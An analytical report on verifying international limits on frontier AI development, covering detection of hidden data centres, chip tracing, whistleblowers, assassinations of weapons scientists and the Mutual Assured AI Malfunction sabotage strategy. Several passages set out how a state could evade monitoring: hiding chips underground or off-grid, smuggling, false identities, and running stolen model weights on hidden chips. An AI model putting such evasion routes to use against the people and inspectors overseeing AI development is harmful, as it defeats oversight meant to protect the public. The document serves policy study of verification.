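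Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites may miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but their conclusion rests on one open study. In it, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed four, all of 3.2 megawatts or less. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better.

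The limit is probably also too optimistic because recognising data centres in a sample is easier than searching a country for them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and databases as well as satellite images. They still expect to miss obscure sites, including many below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

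A state could also hide a site by putting the chips underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult.

The seabed is a less likely hiding place. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules under water. Satellites would probably not detect the heat. But the capsules need the same kind of steelwork as full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Analysts could watch the shipyards and track those ships. Engineers would also have to raise a capsule to reach a broken part, so a disguised building on land would be much easier to run.

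Investigators can also search electricity records for hidden data centres. Offices and shops use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount day and night. At 10 megawatts, such a load is easy to see in a utility's records. But cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads, so a steady load doesn't prove that a site is used for AI. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

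This method also depends on the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a project won't give. A government could power the site off the grid with its own generator. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that some aircraft carriers have reactors of roughly that size. The few states that can build such reactors include those most likely to attempt a large secret project.

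None of these methods can find a company's hidden model. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as admitting that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers.

### Following chips and money

It may be easier to follow chips from the factory than to look for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If their governments cooperated, inspectors could record each new chip and check that it arrived where the buyer said it would. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining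 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unexplained. They treat this as an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though a very loose one, at 100 times the size in the example above. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of them. Tracing helps least when the owner is a large AI company that wants to hide its progress, since it is already known to have chips.

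Smuggling makes sales records even less reliable, because the last recorded buyer may not have the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Court cases and press investigations directly support nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

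Investigators can trace some smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used trade and company records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments and purchases together come to perhaps 500 chips, a tiny fraction of even the lowest smuggling estimate. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments, according to unnamed sources cited in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, but smugglers who have read about the trackers can search for them.

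AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, assumes much better tracking. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips if both opened company records and inspected buyers. According to an estimate quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement might still keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle value of that estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

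Even a small share of a very large stock of chips can be enough for a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s would finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. They would also draw roughly 2 gigawatts, too much for a state to hide in one building, so it would have to split them between many small sites connected over long distances. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that such a network would very probably be discovered. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and therefore has an interest in showing that inspectors could enforce one. But its conclusion is plausible, since every extra site adds another lease, power connection and group of employees to conceal.

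Payments can also reveal a project. Bank records may show large chip purchases or salaries that a company's known business doesn't explain. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, which would stand out in a small company's accounts. The same sum would be hard to notice in a large state's defence budget, which foreign auditors can't inspect anyway, and a big AI company could record the chips as ordinary spending.

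### People who know about the project

A hidden AI project needs people to recruit researchers, install chips and repair the cooling, and any of them could tell an outsider about it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on certain AI research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects.

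Intelligence officers may hear evidence of a hidden AI project without recognising it. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that most of his old colleagues know to report news of terrorism or the Chinese military but could miss a remark about an unusual way of training an AI model. He wants every officer to learn the basics of AI. He also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Many worry about the technology itself, and appeals to its dangers may persuade them more than appeals to patriotism or money.

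AI also makes human sources less reliable and easier to expose. A person with a plausible job title can use a language model to invent years of convincing secrets about a project that doesn't exist, and can forge matching photographs. Cameras and facial recognition make it easier for a security service to follow foreign intelligence officers to their sources. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, because faked documents and images will also make other kinds of intelligence harder to trust.

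A state that believes a false report of a secret AI project might start one of its own in response. Scher cites a 2004 British inquiry for the methods used to uncover secret weapons programmes. That inquiry also examined why the intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong, and it found serious doubts about several of the main human sources.

Whistleblowers need protection and some reason to take the risk. Scher suggests copying a US programme that gives people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian states, he proposes asylum that covers their families. That would help an engineer who could get the whole family out, but China reportedly requires relatives to get approval to travel, which would make this harder.

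An employee who goes public also has to convince people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the public would dismiss a post announcing that AI progress had suddenly accelerated, because people in the industry make such claims all the time. Commenters replied that a whistleblower would need internal papers, messages or samples of the system's work. Taking these could break the law, so an official channel that can receive secret documents would help more than a reward.

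Inspectors could also interview researchers and the officials who oversee them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an AI researcher's own government might supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment. But someone who works on that government's secret project is unlikely to mention it with an official in the room.

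Lie detectors would not solve this problem. Suppose 30,000 researchers take a test, 50 of them work on a secret project, and the test catches 80% of liars but wrongly accuses 10% of honest people. It would flag 40 of the 50, along with 2,995 innocent people. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown such tests to be reliable and would use them only to decide whom to investigate further. In this example, that would still mean investigating about 75 innocent people for each guilty one.

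The last method is to track where researchers work. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter for frontier AI, though the number could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. An agency could follow that many careers through publications, conference lists and professional networking sites, and look for groups of specialists who stop appearing in these sources at about the same time.

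The Shenzhen project shows how a state can get round this. Retired engineers had no employer to notice their absence, and European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees. The false names made it hard even for a colleague inside the compound to report who was there. An analyst might still have noticed that several retired specialists from the same department had moved to the same city.

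### What a hidden team can do without a data centre

A secret project may not need many chips to invent new methods. Scher reports that Peter Barnett studied the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight H100 chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

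The other half needed more hardware, and engineers at AI companies report that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. A hidden team would therefore eventually want to test its discoveries at scale, and the largest clusters would be the ones inspectors already watch. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs there for unpublished methods. This could catch a team that takes its discoveries to a known data centre, but not one with its own large secret site.

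Inspectors would face resistance even at known sites. The code that shows whether a company is obeying the rules is also some of its most valuable property, and a foreign inspector could learn from it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, argues that limiting what inspectors see to protect a country's secrets gives its rival more reason to suspect cheating. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations, though both governments would have to trust it.

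### Privacy and academic freedom

Several of Scher's 28 methods would put researchers under close surveillance. Companies and scientists with the relevant skills might have to install monitoring software on work devices, register research plans in advance and show results to inspectors before publishing them. Some might have to work in secured rooms without their phones. Scher lists the methods as options without recommending all of them, and he warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

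Most of these measures have precedents. US nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and American universities review experiments on human subjects before they begin. Breit's committee and the NSA's voluntary scheme both reviewed papers before publication, but in far smaller fields than AI research, which involves tens of thousands of people and overlaps with nearly every science.

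It would also be hard to define what the rules forbid, because the same discovery may make a dangerous model cheaper to train and a hospital's diagnostic tool cheaper to run. Scher does not specify the boundary, so nobody can yet tell how many researchers the restrictions would affect. If the boundary stayed vague, cautious scientists would avoid whole subjects.

A register of important AI researchers would be dangerous in itself. China's reported travel approvals depend on such a list. A government that compiled one for arms control could later use it to stop researchers from leaving the country, and the people on it might have no way to get their names removed.

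The case for monitoring people depends on where they work. At the few companies that can train the largest models, a secret breach of an agreement could do great harm. Staff there already work under strict confidentiality rules, so software that checks their work devices would be a fairly small addition. Most university researchers don't have the chips to test ideas at scale, so monitoring them all would greatly restrict their freedom and uncover little. One of them might discover a much cheaper way to build powerful AI, but reviewing the large training runs that use such a discovery would address most of that risk without the need to read researchers' email.

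Protected channels for whistleblowers are a better place to start. They intrude on almost nobody, and governments could set them up now, before any agreement exists. They can also expose progress that a company is hiding, which chip tracking and satellites can't.

### When AI systems do most of the research

All detection methods that rely on people become weaker as AI takes over the research. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the experts' work. Tracking tens of thousands of careers would then reveal little, because a project might employ only a handful of scientists.

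*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* explains why AI workers would also keep secrets better than humans. A human team on a secret military project must accept searches, interrogations and years without leaving the site, and many good people would refuse. A company can record everything an AI system writes, erase its memory and copy it thousands of times. It can also use AI to watch the remaining humans for signs that one of them plans to leak information.

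Automation makes some kinds of monitoring easier. Under current law, inspectors could read everything an AI system writes while doing research without violating anyone's privacy. They could also require data centres to run only approved models or to block requests for forbidden research. But these checks work only on chips the inspectors know about, so a state could avoid them by running a stolen copy of a capable model on hidden chips. Scher doubts that AI companies can protect their model weights from the best-equipped states.

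The search would therefore have to concentrate on chips, power and the people who maintain them. Large clusters still need a lot of manual work. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, Teague and colleagues note. Technicians often have to unplug and reseat a cable or clean the end of an optical fibre. At the same rate per chip, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. Even if software did all the research, the site would need technicians on every shift, and at least some of them would probably work out what they were repairing.

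## Killing of weapons scientists and proposals to sabotage AI projects

A few states have tried to kill a rival's weapons scientists when they couldn't arrest them, cut off their money or bargain with them. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, concluded from past plots that governments do this when they believe their existence is at stake and see no military or diplomatic way out. In 2025 three American authors argued that states would attack each other's AI projects for much the same reason.

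Tobey cites a wartime American plan to kidnap or kill the German atomic scientist Werner Heisenberg. In December 1944 Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. According to Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear secrecy, Berg had orders to shoot Heisenberg if anything he said suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg decided not to shoot. The Alsos Mission had already found that Germany had no bomb in prospect, so killing Heisenberg would not have prevented one.

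### Gerald Bull

The Canadian engineer Gerald Bull spent his career trying to launch objects into space from enormous guns. The American and Canadian governments paid for his early research. In 1980 he pleaded guilty in the United States to exporting arms illegally to South Africa and spent several months in prison. By the late 1980s he was working for Saddam Hussein's Iraq on a "supergun" with a barrel more than 170 yards long, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein’s Failed “Supergun”*.

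On 22 March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels. Robbery is an unlikely motive, because the killer left $20,000 in Bull's pockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*. Nobody has admitted the killing or stood trial for it. Bull's family blamed Israel, which denied involvement. His son said that a friend in contact with the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had warned Bull that he was a target, the Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi Files Seized By UN Inspectors Seen As Possible 'Hit Lists'* reported.

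Duns writes in *The Scientist Who Knew Too Much* that the Mossad has always been the Belgian authorities' prime suspect in Bull's killing, and also lists theories that blame the CIA, Iran and Iraq itself. Letters obtained by The Independent show that Bull feared the British Foreign Office in his last months. Israel had a clear motive, but no public evidence settles who killed him.

Three weeks after the murder, British customs officers seized supergun parts bound for Iraq, which never completed the gun. The seizure came too soon to show whether anyone else could have finished it, so it is unclear whether the killing alone would have stopped the project.

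### Iran's nuclear scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear programme and wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The American government denied involvement, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied its own. Iran's investigations added little reliable evidence. Mazyar Ebrahimi confessed on state television to taking part but later told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

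In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Iran and most foreign reporting attributed the killing to Israel, which again did not officially claim responsibility.

The day after its first air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Israeli military publicly named nine scientists it had killed and called them "knowledge centers" of a weapons project, according to JNS's *Israeli strikes slay nine senior Iranian nuclear experts* (2025). They included Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attack.

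The final number of scientists killed is less certain. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14 (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts almost 20, including 11 whom the Israeli military named. Many of their relatives also died. An Israeli strike killed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber's teenage son on 13 June, and another killed Saber later in the war.

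### Missile and drone developers

Mikhail Shatsky's death in December 2024 is the closest known case to the killing of a military AI developer. He was deputy chief designer and head of software at the Mars Design Bureau, a Russian company that makes guidance systems. He reportedly oversaw the modernisation of cruise missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. Colleagues also regarded him as a leading advocate of putting AI into drones, according to NV's *Ukrainian Intelligence eliminates key Russian missile engineer near Moscow* (2024). The reports emphasise his missile work, which was probably the reason he was targeted.

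No Ukrainian official has claimed the killing on the record. Sources in Ukraine's security services said that military intelligence had carried it out, according to *Russian Defence Ministry software designer involved in developing new drones was killed* (Romanenko, 2024). An unnamed source in the armed forces said only that the agency was likely responsible, according to *Ukraine's intelligence kills Russian engineer who was modernizing missiles, source claims* (Fornusek, 2024). Russian police did not comment, and RFE/RL noted that nobody had independently verified the first reports identifying the victim.

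Ukraine does claim some killings. In September 2024 its military intelligence said it had killed Colonel Alexey Kolomeytsev, who reportedly ran a Russian training centre for drone operators (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Ukraine’s military intelligence reports assassination of Russian drone centre head near Moscow*, 2024). Killing him raises fewer legal questions than killing a civilian engineer, because he was an army officer.

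Attacks on people who make drones continued in 2026. In late July a gunman shot Andrei Cherezov, the head of a Russian drone company. On 4 August an attack near Yekaterinburg seriously injured Vladimir Tkachuk, who runs another drone company, and killed his driver. The authorities had not publicly blamed Ukraine for either attack, according to the Romanian report *Șefii fabricilor de drone au devenit țintele asasinilor* by Antena 3.

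Western officials accuse Russia of planning similar attacks in Europe. In 2024 American and German intelligence services reportedly foiled a plot against Armin Papperger, the chief executive of the German arms company Rheinmetall. German police have since arrested two people suspected of spying for Russia on a Bavarian drone maker, whose founder is under police protection. *Russia stepping up plots to kill European arms executives* (2026) reports that five European intelligence agencies see a wider campaign, but its publisher, YAC News, is a small outlet.

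### Whether the killings delayed anything

Iran's programme grew quickly despite the killings of 2010 to 2012. It had roughly 8,600 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Abbasi became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation within months of the attempt on his life. The killings may still have slowed the programme, because some of the dead worked on other problems and Iran might have moved even faster without the attacks. But any delay was too small to show in the part of the programme that inspectors could measure.

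Fakhrizadeh's killing seems to have set back efforts to restrain Iran. Within days, its parliament passed a law that required uranium to be enriched to higher levels and threatened to limit inspections. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Tobey's *Overview* (2020), an updated version of his article, includes an editor's note citing a Washington Post report that the killing would have little effect on the current programme.

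The 2025 killings were much larger, and estimates of their effect differ widely. Zarka said losing "the whole group" had set Iran back by quite a number of years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons had been set back many years, and the CIA's director reportedly agreed, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. But Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only months. All of these estimates except Zarka's include the effects of bombing Iran's nuclear sites, so they can't isolate the effect of the deaths.

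The Institute for Science and International Security makes the best case that the deaths mattered. It argues that some of the dead had rare skills, according to a summary in the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. Ahmadreza Zolfaghari Daryani, for example, was one of the few Iranians who could calculate how much energy a nuclear bomb would release. Israel also used social media to threaten a far larger group of scientists, which may discourage others from taking the dead men's jobs.

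Analysts who expect a shorter delay argue that the knowledge survives. The former American diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick said that blueprints exist and that "the next generation of PhD students will eventually figure it out", as UNB reported. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* adds that other Iranian scientists are in hiding, that Russia could supply expertise, and that the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Hiding makes it harder for the scientists to work together, but also for inspectors to interview them. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* suggests that Iran may also move rebuilt plants underground.

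How much killing scientists delays a weapon depends on what else is holding the project back. Suppose Iran needs 12 months to make enough uranium and, in parallel, six months to finish the bomb's design. Killings that double the design time to 12 months would not delay the bomb, but killings that quadruple it to 24 months would delay it by a year. Zarka could therefore be right that Iran lost skills it will take years to rebuild, even if the programme as a whole loses much less time. CSIS also notes that building a bomb takes a political decision as well as technical skill, and killing scientists may make leaders more willing to make that decision.

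The only estimates of how losing a drone developer affects a weapons programme come from people in the industry. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, told Fox News that removing one engineer or leader can set back an important programme because drone designs change every 10 to 30 days. The same speed could also limit the damage, since a company that loses a few weeks on one version may catch up with the next.

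### Whether civilian scientists are lawful targets

Outside armed conflict, a state that kills a scientist abroad commits murder under local law and, in most lawyers' view, violates the victim's right to life. The state may claim self-defence, but that normally requires an ongoing or imminent attack. Killing a physicist who might help finish a bomb in two years doesn't easily meet this test.

Soldiers are lawful targets in war, but civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats designing and producing weapons as indirect participation. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this should hold for someone whose knowledge could decide a war, such as a nuclear scientist in the Second World War. States have targeted such scientists, as when Britain bombed the housing estate at Peenemünde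 in August 1943 partly to kill German rocket scientists.

Zarka gave Israel's justification for the 2025 killings, saying it targeted the men for personally helping to build a nuclear weapon, not "simply for being scientists." This assumes that Iran was building a nuclear weapon and that each man had a part in it, and both claims are disputed. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Any scientist who belonged to Iran's armed forces would have been a lawful target once the war began, but his family would not. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The military advantage of these killings was small if Iran could replace the scientists within months.

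Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and the historian Abbas Milani object to the killings on moral grounds. In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, they point out that Iranian scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government. Some may therefore have had little choice about their work. Restricted Data calls one attempt to distinguish such killings from assassination "legal and ethical lipstick".

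The Red Cross's position is safer. If helping to design a weapon made a civilian a lawful target, an army could attack engineers at home in any country it was fighting, including engineers who write software for both civilian and military customers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival be the first to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could develop weapons to dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so other states would try to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper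 calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

States would begin by spying on each other's projects, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. These steps target machines rather than researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Such an attack would probably still kill some of the technicians who keep the machines running.

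The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still retaliate, but the resemblance is limited.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival finishes its project |
| What it must detect | Incoming missiles | How close a rival's AI is to superintelligence |
| What the rival risks | Destruction of its country | Loss of the project, and possibly war |
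| Whether the response would work | Almost certainly | Unknown |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison raises a problem for MAIM because MAIM needs each side to see more of the other's work over time, but Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors soon after the June 2025 attacks.

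### Objections and replies

AI developers improve their systems gradually, so it is unclear when a rival should act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors entirely on their own. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. Their example is that nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test this.

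A recursion may be clear in theory but hard to recognise from outside, because a company could hand research over to AI gradually and a foreign intelligence service would have to find out how much humans still did. Another difficulty, raised by David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put this at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier thresholds.

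Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the monitoring would be good enough. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may not reveal how far a rival has got. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing power. Overestimating a rival's progress could be worse. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Arnold also fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to do so, and that states spying to monitor a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

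Whether an attack makes sense depends heavily on good information. As a rough example, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is about to gain dominance, and that an attack would have a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 20% chance of causing war. Attacking would then prevent domination in 5% of cases and cause war in 20%, so it makes sense only if domination is more than four times as bad as war. One misleading intelligence report could raise the government's estimate of the danger to 50%. Attacking would then seem to prevent domination in 25% of cases, and to make sense even if domination were slightly less bad than war.

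Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM, but it would probably be quicker to attack if it had already prepared and publicly promised to do so.

An attack might also fail, especially if a project is spread over many places. A company could rebuild a damaged data centre or move its work elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest projects depend on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and that protecting these would take so much time and effort that a project would struggle to stay competitive. Their reply is fairly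 convincing for the biggest projects now, but would be less so if researchers learned to train powerful models with less hardware.

A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated, and therefore vulnerable. They would have to trust each other not to exploit that vulnerability, which is hard for rivals that are planning sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states protect their projects against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile attacks will be the only threat left.

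That threat may not be believable, because the victim could strike back. In 2018 the US government suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild measures and explain what would lead to harsher ones. This could prevent some misunderstandings, but the rival would also have to believe that a limited attack would stay limited.

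The prospect of sabotage may also not stop a determined government. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its AI work loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, a state that races has a 10% chance of winning, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because states would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, though this is a smaller benefit than the one claimed in the original paper.

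### Later proposals

The defenders of MAIM have since given more weight to negotiation. In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with inspections. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article also concedes that the original paper could have been clearer about whether it was predicting or recommending sabotage.

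Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathered intelligence, kept up in AI and protected its own systems. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting AI projects can look aggressive, but Mazarr wants both sides to disperse and defend their projects so that neither can gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and doesn't try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

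The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and to affect some fields much sooner than others, so no state would face a single moment when it had to attack or be dominated. If he is right, threatening sabotage creates a danger that restraint would avoid. But states would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack if AI that improves itself can turn a lead of months into overwhelming superiority.

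### Attacks on AI projects so far

No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged a frontier AI project or killed its staff. But successful sabotage might be hard to notice, because ordinary faults interrupt large training runs every few hours.

The closest case to an attack on a frontier AI project came during the war between the United States and Iran. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The attacks disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. Amazon also runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude for the US military, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected that service. The data centres were commercial sites in a war zone, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI model.

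Ten days later an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards listed 29 technology sites in the region as possible targets, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a WIRED report that Iran had threatened American AI data centres.

In June 2026 Iran's state broadcaster Press TV accused Israel of killing Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher who had died in Nice, France. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the circumstances of his death were not public when the accusation appeared. An unexplained death and an accusation from a government hostile to Israel do not establish that anyone killed him.
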